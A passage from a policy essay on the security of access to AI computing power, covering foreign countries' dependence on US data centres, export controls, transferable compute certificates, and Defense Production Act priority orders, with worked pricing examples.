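Countries that rely on foreign data centres have the same worry as the startup, on a larger scale. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that nobody can stockpile AI capabilities and that a supplier could cut off access, for example because it wants higher prices or needs the chips for something else. Sanctions, export controls or an attack could also stop the supply. In March 2026, Iranian strikes hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain.

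One proposed remedy is a loose coalition of democracies, without a treaty, that would build data centres on one another's soil and share supply chains. The closest it comes to a guarantee is a suggestion that the United States negotiate preferential terms with members for buying advanced chips, instead of imposing terms on allies as the Biden administration's tiered export rule did. Members would get easier access to hardware, but no stated quantity or date, and no compensation if an export licence failed to arrive.

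Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy for middle powers, recommends firmer commitments through "compute for access" deals, in which a government signs a long-term agreement with an AI developer, tied to data centres. The agreement would secure AI services for the government and set the terms on which the country's companies buy them. OpenAI's deals with individual countries are an early form of this, but Leicht thinks most are too limited to supply a whole economy.

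Leicht divides the importer's risks by how badly the supplier behaves. A supplier that raises prices loses customers if they can switch, so importers should avoid depending on one company. Throttling service to free up chips for the supplier's own training runs is harder to stop, because exporters can always blame constraints that no contract covers. Leicht thinks the worst case, a complete cut-off, is unlikely because it would ruin the exporter's reputation, but he advises countries to keep some secure data centres of their own and to have an allied developer, such as France's Mistral, to fall back on.

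Leicht doesn't expect a contract to prevent a broken promise, so his advice is a form of insurance against one. The Carnegie paper relies on hosting data centres for much the same reason. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Leicht has written a report on AI exports with Winter-Levy, who also co-wrote the Carnegie paper.

### Guarantees and export controls

A foreign buyer probably could not enforce a guarantee against American export controls. If the US government forbids a delivery, the seller can't lawfully make it, and a court would normally excuse the failure. The buyer might recover its payment but would have little chance of forcing the US government to grant a licence. The buyer's own government couldn't rely on trade agreements either, because they usually make exceptions for national security.

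The controls are starting to cover the use of chips as well as the chips themselves. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. An operator may also need a licence to start serving such a company with chips it already has. A bill that the House has passed would go further and let the department control remote access to chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early December members of both parties were trying to add stricter chip export controls to the annual defence bill.

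These measures mainly target China, so startups in allied countries have much less to fear today. But the November rule shows that American law could reach an ally even if the chips are on its own soil. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that hosting even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute would still give a country influence if it could credibly threaten to take the machines offline.

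A transferable certificate would give a foreign startup more modest protection. Suppose the startup holds a certificate for 720 hours on 64 chips in Texas, and the US government bars companies from its country from using them. If the rule still allows the startup to sell the certificate, it can sell to an approved American buyer. At a market price of $6 per chip-hour, it would receive $276,480, enough to rent a similar cluster in a country that will still serve it, if one is available. With an ordinary reservation that it couldn't resell, it might get back only the $138,240 it had paid.

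### When the government goes to the front of the queue

American startups face a different risk, which comes from their own government. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fulfil contracts needed for national defence before any others. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) argues that the government could use this power to obtain GPUs. On Dodge's reading, the president would first have to find that the chips are scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, and the Biden administration used the same power in 2022 during a shortage of baby formula.

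Dodge considers purchases from chipmakers. The Act has a fund for buying what national defence requires, normally capped at $750 million. At his top price of $30,000 per H100, that would buy 25,000 chips, leaving nothing for buildings or power. These purchases would affect certificate holders indirectly, by delaying chips that issuers had ordered. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider using the same legal power for scarce electrical equipment and warn that it could fail to work as intended in such a fast-moving industry. If the government took the transformers meant for the issuer's unfinished hall, the issuer's 200 waiting chips would be delayed further.

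An order to rent out running machines would affect the startup much sooner. The priority power seems to allow such an order, because it covers the use of equipment as well as the sale of goods. An older version of the U.S. Code's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* chapter defines the fleet partly as aircraft allocated to the military under section 101 of the Act, the section that contains this power.

Suppose the government orders 160 chips for March from the issuer with 800 running. The issuer has promised 320 of these to the AI lab and 384 to six certificate holders, and keeps 96 spare. The issuer would use up the spares and still need 64 more chips, the size of one certificate. It would probably take the startup's, since the lab is a bigger customer. The remaining customers would suffer too, because with no spares left, the issuer would need all 100 of its servers working to supply everyone. With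 an average of 4% out for repair, the chance of that at any given moment is below 2%.

The startup could not expect damages. The Act protects companies from liability for failures that result from obeying an order. Dodge accepts that government purchases could displace important private uses of the chips but doesn't discuss compensating the customers who lose them. A certificate therefore has to specify compensation in advance. If it required only a refund, the issuer could profit from the order. At $4 an hour, the government would pay the issuer $184,320 for chip time the startup had bought for $138,240.

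A better clause would give the startup whatever the government pays for its chips. The issuer would keep the original $138,240, as if it had delivered, and the startup would have $184,320 to spend on another cluster. If the government paid less than $3 an hour, the startup should get its refund instead, so that it doesn't lose money as well as the cluster. The clause should cover any law with the same effect, because Congress has to renew most of the Act's powers periodically and could replace them with something broader.
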